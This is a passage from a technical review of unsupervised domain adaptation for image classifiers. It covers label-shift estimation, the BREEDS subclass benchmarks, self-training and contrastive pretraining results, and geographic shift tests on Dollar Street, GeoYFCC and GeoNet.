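Whether re-weighting helps also depends on the metric. Suppose a classifier gives every picture a shop probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, and is right for 80 percent of shops and 80 percent of monasteries. On a target with 90 percent shops, correct re-weighting raises the 0.2 to 0.69, so the classifier labels every picture a shop. Overall accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent, but the per-class average falls from 80 to 50 percent. A developer who needs to find monasteries should therefore not re-weight, even with an accurate estimate of the class proportions.

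### Estimating the target's proportions

The weights depend on Pₜ(y), which is unobserved and has to be estimated. RLSbench estimates it both by maximum likelihood and by the method of Lipton and colleagues, which solves equations built from the classifier's error rates on the source data. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) still describes these as the two dominant approaches.

In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) revived an older algorithm by Saerens and colleagues for computing the maximum-likelihood estimate.

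1. Start with the source proportions as a guess for the target.
2. Re-weight the prediction for every target image by the current guess, using the formula above.
3. Average the re-weighted probabilities over all the target images. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

On the target with 90 percent shops, the crude classifier gives 74 percent of the pictures a score of 0.8 and the rest a score of 0.2. If the source was balanced, the estimated share of shops rises from 50 percent to 64, then 73, then 78, and eventually settles at the true 90 percent.

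This works because the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 80 percent of the source pictures scored at 0.8 are shops. Neural networks are often overconfident. If the classifier made the same mistakes but reported 0.99 and 0.01, the estimate would settle at 74.5 percent. Alexandari and colleagues therefore first use held-out source data to calibrate the network's probabilities, with a separate correction for each class.

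Under strict label shift, both estimates are guaranteed to approach the true proportions as the samples grow. This guarantee does not extend to relaxed label shift, but Garg and colleagues tested the estimators there anyway.

They do prove a limit on the damage for the method of Lipton and colleagues. With unlimited data,

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ k ‖w‖ κ V,

where ŵ are the estimated weights, w the true ones and k the number of classes. V measures how much the classifier's predictions for images of the same class differ between the domains. The condition number κ of the confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class, is large when two classes are hard to tell apart. With two balanced classes, for example, κ is 1.25 if the classifier recognizes 90 percent of each but 5 if it recognizes only 60 percent.

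In the earlier example where the recognition rate for shops fell from 90 to 70 percent because the target shops were unfamiliar, V is 0.2 and κ is about 1.5. The bound on the error in the weights is about 1.05, and the actual error is 0.73. The bound is not very loose there, but a developer cannot compute it because V depends on target labels.

The harm from an error of that size depends on the target's true class proportions. When 90 percent of the target pictures showed shops, the estimate was 64 percent, so re-weighting moved predictions in the right direction but not far enough. If the target is instead half shops and half monasteries, like the source, and recognition drops by the same amount, the classifier labels only 45 percent of the pictures as shops, and the estimated share of shops is 36 percent. A shop that the network scored at 0.55 then falls to 0.40 after re-weighting and is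 misclassified. The estimator treats a change in how shops look as a change in how many there are, so re-weighting further reduces accuracy on the class that the network was already recognizing less well.

Adaptation can reduce this problem. On images and tables, Garg and colleagues found that adapted networks often estimated the target's class proportions better than source-only networks did. This is plausible because a network that handles the target's style well makes more similar errors in the two domains. Adaptation therefore improves the second correction, as well as benefiting from both corrections.

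### Newer estimators

Since RLSbench, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) has added another estimator of class proportions. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) develops statistical theory for quantities estimated from an unlabeled target, but still assumes strict label shift, meaning that the images within a class stay the same. Such theory makes the estimate more precise when that assumption holds. It does not correct the error in the unfamiliar shops example, which would remain even with infinitely many photographs.

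Two papers relax the label shift assumption but are more specific than relaxed label shift about what may change. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) uses several source domains and allows a fraction of them to be arbitrarily corrupted, provided that the rest obey label shift. *A generalized approach to label shift* allows class proportions to change differently for different values of some chosen features, as when a disease becomes more common among the old but not among the young. Photographs from another continent may not satisfy either paper's assumptions.

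### Random proportions and real places

RLSbench's 560 pairs come from only 56 natural pairs, so they are not 560 independent pieces of evidence. Garg and colleagues say that five of the datasets (CIFAR-10, two from BREEDS, VisDA and one tabular dataset) are enough to reproduce the main findings and failures. Having so many pairs therefore helps more in measuring how performance changes with the severity of label shift than in covering different kinds of visual change.

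The simulation also draws the new class proportions at random, regardless of which classes are difficult, and leaves the pictures within each target class unchanged. When a developer moves a classifier to another country, the classes that become more common may also be the ones whose appearance changes most. Monasteries, for instance, could be both more numerous and less like those in the source data. Both corrections depend on the classifier recognizing such a class at least moderately well, so they could fail where they are most needed.

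The relation could also be favorable, since even a rough estimate of the common target classes' proportions would help if those classes look much as they did in the source. Garg and colleagues advise caution about the results because relaxed label shift does not specify how the images within a class may change. The BREEDS datasets in their collection include a severe change of this kind, in which the target's subclasses never appear in the source.

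## Tests on unseen subclasses with BREEDS

BREEDS tests adaptation to a target whose classes contain subclasses that the source lacks. Santurkar and colleagues built it with balanced classes and took all the images from ImageNet, so the two domains have the same style. Networks trained only on the source still lose 29 to 46 points of accuracy on the new subclasses. Adaptation recovers part of the loss, and self-training usually recovers more than distribution matching.

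### How the datasets divide ImageNet

Most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are narrow, such as gibbon or trimaran. BREEDS groups them into superclasses, which become the labels of a new task, and splits the subclasses of each superclass between source and target. In the Living-17 dataset, for example, the label "ape" covers gibbons and orangutans in the source and gorillas and chimpanzees in the target. A network trained on the first two has to recognize the other two as apes, but it doesn't have to tell them apart.

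ImageNet's classes belong to the WordNet hierarchy, which groups words by meaning. It puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", although they look nothing alike. Its branch for dogs is 25 times as large as the one for cats, so groups at the same depth can differ greatly in how specific they are. Some entries also have two parents, which would make the superclasses overlap. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited the hierarchy by hand, deleting abstract groups, moving entries so that those at the same depth were about equally specific, and dropping some classes that did not fit.

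A program can then create a dataset from the edited hierarchy. It takes the groups at a chosen depth, randomly draws the same number of subclasses from each, and randomly assigns half of them to each domain.

| Dataset | Superclasses | Subclasses in each | Example | In the source | In the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | Bird | King penguin, quail and 8 others | Goose, albatross and 8 others |
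| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | Insect | Lacewing, fly, grasshopper, sulphur butterfly | Long-horned beetle, leafhopper, dung beetle, admiral |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | Ape | Gibbon, orangutan | Gorilla, chimpanzee |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | Boat | Gondola, trimaran | Catamaran, canoe |

Some groups still combine dissimilar objects. Entity-30 includes knee pads in footwear, and a network that learned "fruit" from strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and apples has to apply the label to acorns and corn. In Non-living-26, the source timepieces are digital watches and stopwatches, while the target timepieces include parking meters. Unlabeled photographs provide little evidence that parking meters belong with watches, so probably no UDA method can recover all of the lost accuracy.

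### The drop in accuracy, for networks and for people

Santurkar and colleagues trained several networks on the source subclasses and tested them on new images from both domains. They also retrained only the final layer of these networks with target labels. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy, final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
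| Entity-13 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 |
| Entity-30 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 |
| Living-17 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 |

On Living-17, retraining the final layer recovers 28 of the 34 lost points. The features therefore separate the target classes fairly well, and much of the error comes from applying the source's decision boundaries to those features. Johansson and colleagues found the same with DANN's features on digits. The retrained networks still did worse than networks trained entirely on the target.

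The size of the drop depends on how the subclasses are divided. Target accuracy was much lower when Santurkar and colleagues kept closely related subclasses together in one domain than when they split them between domains, so that each target subclass had a near relative in the source. After they retrained the final layer, the networks did about equally well on all these splits.

Paid online workers tried the task to check that people could do it. Each worker saw 20 source images from each of two superclasses, without the superclasses' names, and sorted 12 new images into the two groups. Accuracy fell only slightly when the new images showed target subclasses, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the drop was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choices, the best network did better than the workers on source subclasses but worse on target subclasses. The names were hidden to keep workers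 from using prior knowledge, but anyone who has seen a gorilla can guess what a group of gibbons and orangutans represents. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the superclasses make sense to people than that people could learn them from 20 pictures.

Santurkar and colleagues also tested training methods that use no target images but make networks less sensitive to altered images. Erase noise, which blanks out a random block of each training image, raised target accuracy by at most 1.4 points and sometimes lowered it. Adversarial training, which uses small image changes chosen to cause mistakes, raised it by at most 0.8 points and lowered it by as much as 4.3. Most of these differences are within the margins of error. Adding random pixel noise or repainting the training images in other styles lowered target accuracy by 7 to 16 points. Repainting destroys texture, so its poor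 result suggests that textures such as fur or scales help a network recognize unfamiliar subclasses.

### DANN and SENTRY

In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran DANN and SENTRY on Living-17 and Entity-30 without ImageNet pretraining. Both methods started from a source-only network trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data) and continued for 400 more. That network's target accuracy was 60.2 percent on Living-17 and 52.7 percent on Entity-30. The table gives the target accuracy after adaptation.

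| Checkpoint | DANN, Living-17 | SENTRY, Living-17 | DANN, Entity-30 | SENTRY, Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 65.6 | 75.5 | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| Best source accuracy | 67.4 | 79.2 | 53.3 | 63.5 |
| Best target accuracy (oracle) | 69.6 | 79.9 | 59.1 | 64.1 |
| Last, after shorter training | 65.7 | 60.7 | 55.9 | 54.7 |

Neither method fell below the source-only baseline. But Shen and colleagues chose the learning rates by target test accuracy, so every row includes some oracle selection. When they chose the checkpoint by source accuracy, DANN gained only 0.6 points on Entity-30, much as its gain on DomainNet vanished in the re-runs. Under the same rule, SENTRY gained 19 points on Living-17 and 11 on Entity-30.

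SENTRY's gain depends on thorough initial training on the source data. For the last row, Shen and colleagues shortened that training to between 100 and 150 epochs, and SENTRY then scored only half a point higher on Living-17 than the fully trained source-only network.

They also tried contrastive pretraining, which trains a network without labels to give similar features to altered copies of one image and different features to different images. They used SwAV, a version that compares the clusters the copies fall into, and then trained the network on source labels. When pretrained on unlabeled images from both domains, the network reached 75.1 percent on Living-17 and 62.0 percent on Entity-30. When pretrained on source images alone, it reached 62.7 and 52.3 percent, about the same as source-only training with equally strong augmentation. The improvement therefore came from the unlabeled target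 images, which DANN and SENTRY also use.

### How labels can spread to an unseen subclass

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, explain how a network could learn that gorillas are apes without any labeled gorillas. They divide the images into groups, each with a source part Sᵢ and a target part Tᵢ of the same class. A group may be very narrow, as in their example, which pairs poodles eating dog food in the source with Labradors eating meat in the target.

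Every image has a set of altered copies, such as crops and recolored versions. Two images in a group are neighbors if they share a copy. Whole photographs of a gibbon and a gorilla look different, but a close crop of dark fur from one could be nearly the same as a crop from the other. The theory also applies when copies are compared by their features instead of their pixels, which makes such overlaps more likely.

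The main assumption is called expansion. For every set A that contains at most half of a group, the set N(A) of its neighbors, including A itself, must satisfy

P(N(A)) ≥ min(c P(A), 1), for some c greater than 1,

where P gives equal weight to the group's source and target parts. No part of a group can then be isolated from the rest. If the gorillas had no neighbors among the other apes, they would form such an isolated part and the assumption would fail.

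The procedure starts with a teacher, a classifier trained on the source. A classifier is consistent if at most a share μ of images have some copy that it labels differently from the original. Among consistent classifiers, the procedure picks the one that agrees best with the teacher on source images. Such a classifier might label most of the ape group correctly but call some gorillas monkeys.

1. Let A be the gorillas for which the classifier predicts "monkey" on the original and on every copy.
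2. By expansion, A has neighbors outside itself, and their share is at least (c − 1) P(A).
3. Each of these neighbors has a copy in common with an image in A, and the classifier calls that copy a monkey. If it also called the neighbor and all its other copies monkeys, the neighbor would belong to A. The neighbor must therefore be inconsistent.
4. Inconsistent images make up at most a share μ, so P(A) is at most μ / (c − 1).

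With c = 1.5 and μ = 0.01, A can contain at most 2 percent of the images. A consistent classifier thus has to give nearly all of a group the same label, and agreement with the teacher on the source part makes that label the right one for most groups. Cai and colleagues turn this argument into a bound on the target error:

εₜ ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rμ/γ.

Here r is the largest ratio between a group's share of the target and its share of the source. Within every source group, the teacher must predict the correct class more often than any single wrong class, by a margin of at least γ. With c = 1.5, r = 1 and γ = 0.8, the error bound is 5 percent if μ is 0.001 but 50 percent if μ is 0.01, so the bound is useful only when copies almost never cross from one class to another.

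The teacher can be wrong about every target image without affecting the procedure, which uses it only on source images. FixMatch lacks this protection because its pseudo-labels are predictions on target images. The theorem also does not guarantee that ordinary training will find the consistent classifier described above.

The formula also shows when propagation fails. If gorillas have no neighbors among the source apes, a classifier can call all of them monkeys and still be fully consistent. Cai and colleagues show that additional unlabeled images can fix this if they fill the gap between the two parts of a group. If crops of gorillas often match crops of monkeys, even the correct classifier is inconsistent on many images, so μ is large. If a rare source group becomes common in the target, r increases, and the bound increases in proportion to it.

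Shen and colleagues roughly checked these conditions by training classifiers to tell two sets of heavily altered images apart. They treated a high error as a sign that the sets overlap.

| Sets compared | Living-17 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, different domains | 36.6% | 27.4% |
| Different classes, same domain | 21.4% | 32.9% |
| Different classes, different domains | 19.6% | 25.1% |

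On Living-17, source and target images of the same superclass overlap more than images of different superclasses, which favors propagation from gibbons to gorillas. On DomainNet, images of two classes in the same style overlap more than images of the same class in two styles. The theory therefore suits BREEDS better than it suits a benchmark of style shifts. The classifier errors used to measure overlap are useful only for comparison, because the classifiers had few training images and probably overstate the overlap.

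### FixMatch on Entity-30

Cai and colleagues tested the idea with FixMatch on Entity-30. They started all their networks from SwAV features pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet images, because the features of related subclasses should lie close together.

| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 91.9 | 56.7 |
| DANN | 92.8 | 61.0 |
| MDD | 92.7 | 64.0 |
| FixMatch | 90.9 | 72.6 |

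On BREEDS, FixMatch gained 15.9 points, compared with 7.2 for MDD and 4.3 for DANN, though DANN's accuracy varied by more than 4.3 points between runs. On the older benchmarks, continuing to train an MDD network with FixMatch added only 0.7 points on Office-31 and 1.6 on Office-Home.

The comparison on Entity-30 favored FixMatch in some ways. Cai and colleagues tried three weights for its consistency loss but left DANN and MDD at their default settings. FixMatch also started from the fully trained source-only network and trained for another 30 epochs. Finally, it included distribution alignment, which pushes the predicted class proportions toward those of the labeled data. FixMatch reached 68.5 percent without distribution alignment, so about four points of its gain came from a technique that suits Entity-30 because the classes are equally common in both domains.

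The baseline may also be low. Shen and colleagues pretrained SwAV on a larger unlabeled collection that contained both domains, then trained only a final layer on the source labels of Entity-30, and reached 65.9 percent accuracy. FixMatch's gain over that result would be about 7 points instead of 16, though the two studies may have used different random splits into source and target.

### Transfer through the final layer

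The choice of final layer can make a large difference even when the features stay the same. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Separability*, pretrained a network on unlabeled images from both domains and compared ways of building a linear classifier from the source labels. Their own method averages the features of each source class, which gives a vector bᵢ for class i. It then assigns an image with features f(x) to the class with the highest score

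f(x) · Σᵗ⁻¹ bᵢ,

where Σ is the average of f(x) f(x)ᵀ over unlabeled images. With t = 1, the matrix has no effect. With t = 2, it gives more weight to the directions in which the features vary most, which HaoChen and colleagues expect to be less noisy.

| Final layer | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on source labels in the usual way | 54.7 | 46.4 |
| Class averages, t = 1 | 67.4 | 62.3 |
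| Class averages, t = 2 | 72.0 | 65.1 |

The better classifier adds 17 to 19 points. Plain class averages were less accurate than the usual final layer on the source, so selecting by source accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. The usual layer is a weak baseline here, since Santurkar and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 did better, with 58.2 and 51.2 percent on these datasets. The averages with t = 2 still beat that network by about 14 points on both.

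HaoChen and colleagues prove that such a classifier can transfer under a weaker condition than the one Cai and colleagues need. The condition is that target images of a class are more strongly connected to source images of that class than to source images of other classes. It does not matter how strongly the classes are connected within one domain. In the overlap estimates above, both Living-17 and DomainNet meet this condition, though DomainNet by only about two percentage points.

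### Combining contrastive pretraining with self-training

*Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) reports the most useful accuracies for a developer. The team, some of whom also worked on RLSbench, trained every network from random weights, used each method's recommended settings, and selected models by accuracy on held-out source images. The source-only baseline used strong augmentation.

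| Dataset | Source-only | FixMatch | SwAV pretraining | SwAV, then FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 68.3 | 77.9 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Entity-30 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| Living-17 | 60.3 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 82.2 |
| Non-living-26 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 62.2 |

FixMatch alone gained 10 to 11 points on all four datasets without target labels. The combination gained 14 to 22 points. It reached 72.0 percent accuracy on Entity-30, close to the 72.6 percent that Cai and colleagues reported for a similar combination, so their final accuracy is more credible than the size of their gain.

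Because the subclasses were divided at random, a network trained on target labels should be about as accurate on the target as Santurkar and colleagues' ResNet-50 was on the source, where it scored 88 to 92 percent. With those accuracies as ceilings, FixMatch's relative gain ranges from roughly 26 percent on Non-living-26 to 41 percent on Entity-13, and the combination's from roughly 39 to 68 percent.

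These gains are larger than the 2 and 5 points that MCC kept on Office-31 and Office-Home under fair selection. But the Office networks started from a backbone pretrained on labeled images, which raised the baseline and left less to gain. The BREEDS results are still good evidence that adaptation can help with more than changes of style.

### Balanced classes, one collection and pretrained backbones

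Class proportions in BREEDS barely differ between the source and target domains, so it avoids the label shift that caused most of the failures in the previous experiments. This helps DANN, SENTRY and Cai and colleagues' version of FixMatch. Garg and colleagues found that across the RLSbench datasets, which include all four from BREEDS, gains turned into losses when the label shift was severe. FixMatch's 10-point gains are therefore a guide only for targets whose class proportions are close to the source's, or for methods that successfully correct for label shift.

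All the photographs also come from one collection. Santurkar and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a drop in accuracy then reflects the new subclasses and not a different camera or way of gathering images. Using one collection also makes the task easier than a real change of place, where the surroundings change along with the objects. RLSbench adds target images from ImageNetV2, a later attempt to collect a matching test set, both with and without the change of subclasses. BREEDS is harsher than most real targets in another respect, since none of its source subclasses appear in the target. Santurkar and colleagues note that the same method could produce milder shifts, in which the two domains share subclasses but in different proportions.

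The usual ImageNet-pretrained backbone would spoil the test because gorilla and chimpanzee are both ImageNet classes, so it has already learned from labeled examples of the "unseen" apes. Shen and colleagues and the 2023 study of contrastive learning and self-training avoided this by starting from random weights. Cai and colleagues pretrained on the same images without their labels, which UDA allows, but even their source-only network had therefore trained on target images. A developer with photographs from another country would normally start from a strong pretrained backbone, which may already recognize many of the varieties missing from the labeled source. The large gains on BREEDS come from networks without that advantage, so adaptation may improve a strong pretrained backbone less.

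## Tests on household and web photographs from other continents

In photographs from another continent, the class proportions, the objects' surroundings and the mix of subclasses all change together, whereas the earlier tests mostly kept these shifts separate. Prabhu and colleagues tested four adaptation methods on two targets of this kind. The best, selective self-training, closed 31 percent of the gap between the source-only model and the ceiling on one target and 17 percent on the other. The other three, MMD, DANN and SENTRY, gained about one point at most.

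### Recognition in rich and poor homes

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) motivated these tests. The researchers ran six recognition systems, five of them commercial cloud services, on 20,455 photographs from 117 classes in Dollar Street, for which photographers recorded household objects in homes around the world along with each family's monthly income. Annotators judged whether any of a system's top five guesses matched the label. Average accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with less than $50 a month than for homes with more than $3,500. It was about 15 to 20 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

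Since poor homes are more common in some countries than in others, DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,221 photographs from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income. Their examples suggest that both the objects and their surroundings affect accuracy. All six systems labeled soap from a home in Nepal as food, and toothbrushes were harder to recognize in homes without a bathroom.

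Newer networks are more accurate for every income group, but most of the gap between groups remains. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the following percentages for three large pretrained networks, using a procedure from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022). The procedure counts a photograph as a hit if the right class is among the network's top five predictions.

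| Network | Low income | Medium | High | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 | 65.9 | 85.6 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 83.3 | 90.5 | 74.0 | 89.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 76.7 | 90.7 |

The recognition gap between high- and low-income households fell from 26.9 points with SEERv2 to 21.3 with DINOv3. The DINOv3 gap is twice the gap from 2019, but the income groups and scoring differ, so the increase does not show that recognition has become less equal.

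In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in networks that, like CLIP, learn from captioned images. Zero-shot accuracy on Dollar Street differed by 28 to 33 points between the best and worst income groups, little better than for the previous version. But the networks reached 91 to 96 percent on GeoDE, which contains crowd-sourced photographs of 40 common objects from six regions. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on which objects and homes a dataset includes.

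Part of the gap comes from the labels. DeVries and colleagues noticed that some "refrigerators" in poor homes were pots used to keep things cool. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used an automated comparison and found that the label did not match the object shown in about 38 percent of Dollar Street images. They then searched for images by function instead of name, for example "object that provides a place to sleep" instead of "bed". This narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, although CLIP retrieved fewer of the right images overall. Adaptation can't fix this part of the gap, because unlabeled photographs don't show that a clay pot counts as a refrigerator.

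### Dollar Street-DA and GeoYFCC-DA

Prabhu and colleagues built their first test, Dollar Street-DA, from photographs in 128 Dollar Street categories. They removed categories that were too broad ("play areas") or subjective ("most loved items"), and those with fewer than 50 images. They then deleted duplicates and merged near-identical categories, such as "plates" and "plates of food", which left 58 categories. The source has 2,930 images from North America and Europe, and the target has 8,813 from Africa, Asia and South America.

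The second test, GeoYFCC-DA, is a subset of GeoYFCC, a collection of 1.1 million web photographs. A program had labeled these by matching users' tags to ImageNet category names, leaving out the 1,000 classes on which most backbones are pretrained. Many labels were wrong, so Prabhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the source images and kept only classes with more than 25 percent accuracy on held-out source images. They also checked random examples and dropped classes with many labeling errors. The final dataset has 68 categories, with 24,100 source images from North America and 59,400 target images from Asia, Australia and South America.

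The 25 percent rule may have removed difficult classes along with badly labeled ones. GeoYFCC-DA is also a weaker test of shifts related to poverty than Dollar Street-DA, because its target includes Australia and has no images from Africa.

### Results for four methods

All the networks were ResNet-50s. Prabhu and colleagues trained each one on the source for 50 epochs, then adapted it for 100 more on Dollar Street-DA or 40 on GeoYFCC-DA. The table gives per-class average accuracy on a fifth of the target images, followed by the relative gain.

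| Method | Dollar Street-DA | Relative gain | GeoYFCC-DA | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 54.66 | – | 42.88 | – |
| MMD | 55.77 | 8% | 43.53 | 5% |
| DANN | 54.80 | 1% | 42.64 | −2% |
| SENTRY | 55.73 | 8% | 42.58 | −2% |
| Selective self-training | 58.71 | 31% | 45.22 | 17% |
| Target-supervised ceiling | 67.73 | 100% | 56.78 | 100% |

Only the gain from selective self-training on Dollar Street-DA is clearly larger than the noise. Prabhu and colleagues ran each method three times on this dataset. Self-training raised accuracy by 4.05 points, and its accuracy varied across runs with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The gains for MMD and SENTRY are only about twice their standard errors. The researchers ran each method once on GeoYFCC-DA, so the losses of 0.2 and 0.3 points for DANN and SENTRY are weak evidence of negative transfer. The 2.3-point gain for self-training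 is more credible because self-training also improved accuracy on Dollar Street-DA.

SENTRY gained 11 and 15 points on long-tailed Office-Home and DomainNet but one point or nothing here, measured by per-class averages in both cases. Label shift alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because SENTRY could cope with a large change in class proportions when the images differed in style.

The other results look less unusual beside re-runs of the old benchmarks. In Lalou and colleagues' experiments on Office-31 and Office-Home, DANN's relative gains were also small and MMD's were negative. Even MCC, which Prabhu and colleagues did not test, covered only about a third of the gap, much like selective self-training on Dollar Street-DA. The geographic gains are very small compared with those in the original papers, but much of that difference disappears when the older methods are measured against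 a well-trained baseline.

### How the design affects the gains

Class proportions caused less trouble here than they would for many developers. Prabhu and colleagues drew equal numbers of source images from each class during training, which Tan and colleagues had found to help DANN considerably. Prabhu's team reported only per-class averages, so we do not know whether adaptation raised overall accuracy.

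The comparison between methods is also not quite fair, because the two self-training methods used a different final layer. It divides each feature vector z by its length before comparing it with a weight vector w for each class:

p(class k) ∝ exp( wₖ · z / (0.05 ‖z‖) ).

The length of z then has no effect on the prediction. HaoChen and colleagues' experiments on BREEDS showed that the final layer can have a large effect, so some of self-training's 4-point gain could come from this change. SENTRY used the same layer and gained only 1 point, which suggests that the layer alone was not enough. The published comparison does not include a source-only network with the modified layer, which would have settled the question.

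The test images were also among the unlabeled images used for adaptation. That is reasonable for a developer with a fixed collection to classify, but the gain might be smaller for photographs that arrive later, since the network could not train on them first. Prabhu and colleagues also do not explain how they chose hyperparameters. If they chose them by target accuracy, that would have inflated the gains further.

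The ceiling, on the other hand, may make adaptation look less effective than it was. On Dollar Street-DA, the network that sets the ceiling trained on about 7,050 labeled images, while the source-only network trained on about 2,640. On GeoYFCC-DA, it had more than twice as many as the source-only network. Some of the 13- and 14-point gaps must therefore reflect the amount of labeled data instead of geography. If the ceiling on Dollar Street-DA were instead a network that trained on only 2,640 target images and reached 63 percent, selective self-training's relative gain would be about 49 percent instead of 31.

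Wrong test labels affect the relative gains on GeoYFCC-DA less, because they shrink the gain and the gap by about the same factor. Wrong labels can still hurt training, and they make small differences harder to detect.

Dollar Street-DA has a small test set of about 1,760 images, or 30 per class on average. DANN's gain of 0.14 points amounts to two or three more correct answers in one class of that size.

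### Measuring subclass shift by clustering

Neither dataset labels subclasses such as brooms and mops, so Prabhu and colleagues estimated them.

1. For each class, they computed features for all source and target images with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.
2. They grouped the images by agglomerative clustering, which starts with every image on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. Each final cluster stood for a subclass.
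3. They calculated what share of the class's source images and what share of its target images fell into each cluster.
4. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of shares, which is the least amount of movement needed to turn one set into the other.

As an invented example, suppose cleaning equipment is 20 percent brooms, 50 percent vacuum cleaners and 30 percent mops in the source, and 60, 10 and 30 percent in the target. If every pair of clusters is one unit apart, the distance is 0.4, because 40 percent of the images would have to move from vacuum cleaners to brooms. On both datasets, the average distance was much larger between the geographic domains than between random splits of the same sizes.

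Prabhu and colleagues then checked whether adaptation was less effective on classes with more subclass shift. For each class, they averaged accuracy over its clusters and calculated how far selective self-training fell short of the ceiling. The correlation between this shortfall and the Wasserstein distance was 0.44 for the 40 Dollar Street-DA classes with the most shift, and 0.39 on GeoYFCC-DA.

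These correlations are moderate. In a straight-line fit, subclass shift would account for about 19 percent of the variation in the shortfall on Dollar Street-DA and 15 percent on GeoYFCC-DA. With only 40 classes, a 95 percent interval around 0.44 is about 0.15 to 0.66. Prabhu and colleagues do not give the correlation for all 58 classes or say why they left out the 18 with the least shift.

The clusters may also reflect differences in background, because a ResNet's features respond to it. Identical toothbrushes could fall into separate clusters if some were photographed in bathrooms and others against bare walls. Prabhu and colleagues looked at random images from some clusters and found that they mostly showed distinct kinds of object, but this does not rule out an effect of context. Human labels would better separate the kind of object from its context. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition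 Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators marked how each of about 14,000 Dollar Street images differed from three typical images of its class, for example in pose, size, style or type.

*OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) supports the broader idea that distances between image features help predict lost accuracy. Zhang, Betti and colleagues trained networks on one country and tested them on another, without adaptation. They compared the lost accuracy with a feature distance similar to Prabhu and colleagues', computed over all of the two countries' images at once. The rank correlation was about 0.71 on GeoYFCC but only 0.34 on GeoDE. Physical distance between countries had a weaker correlation on GeoYFCC, at 0.42. Because the feature distance ignores classes, it mixes subclass shift with changes in context and class proportions and cannot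 show which caused the loss.

The evidence on context from Prabhu and colleagues is weaker still. They applied GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, to the self-trained network's mistakes. In many of their examples it highlighted the background, but the examples were selected, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the mistakes came from unfamiliar surroundings.

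### Splitting homes by income

Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that appearance can vary more within a region than between regions, for instance because of income. A split by continent puts rich and poor homes in the same target domain. In *Classification for everyone*, Jindal, Singh and Gadgil (2023) instead split Dollar Street at a monthly income of $600 and used the richer homes as the source.

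Their ResNet-18 had a top-5 accuracy of 86 percent on the richer homes and 63 percent on the poorer ones. A network trained on the poorer homes reached 74 percent on them, so training with target labels recovered only 11 points of the 23-point drop. The other 12 points may come from harder photographs, less suitable labels or differences in the amount of training data, and we should not expect a UDA method to recover all of them.

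Jindal and colleagues also tried ADDA, an adversarial method that trains a separate feature extractor for the target until a domain classifier cannot tell target features from source features. They describe the results as "not as good as expected" and suggest that the shift was too large. They give no accuracy for the adapted network, and their plan included retraining its classifier with target labels, so their result only weakly supports Prabhu and colleagues' finding that DANN performed poorly.

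## GeoNet and adaptation between the United States and Asia

Dollar Street-DA is too small to measure slight gains and losses well. GeoNet, the dataset by Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker, has more than 750,000 images. In its original experiments, all eight adaptation methods did worse than source-only training, whether adapting to Asia or to the United States. In later experiments with a stronger backbone, adaptation improved accuracy on objects, but most methods still lost accuracy when adapting a scene classifier from the United States to Asia.

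### Scenes, objects and classes found in one region

GeoNet has three parts, each with American and Asian photographs.

| Part | Task | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| GeoPlaces | Recognize the type of place | 205, the same in both regions |
| GeoImNet | Recognize an object, animal or other ImageNet category | 600, the same in both regions |
| GeoUniDA | Recognize the category or answer "unknown" | 62 in both regions, plus 138 in each region that the other lacks |

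The scene classes come from Places-205, a standard collection for scene recognition. The GeoImNet photographs come from WebVision, a collection of web images found by searching for ImageNet category names. GPS coordinates show where each photograph was taken.

People labeled the GeoPlaces test images, but for the Asian training images Kalluri and colleagues relied on the tags that users had attached to their photographs. Tags are less reliable than labels, since a picture tagged "monastery" might show a meal someone ate nearby. The organizers of the GeoNet Challenge (2023), a competition on this dataset, describe the label noise in the training data as prominent. They ranked entries by top-3 accuracy instead of top-1 because of this noise and because some classes may be equivalent.

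### Context, design and class proportions

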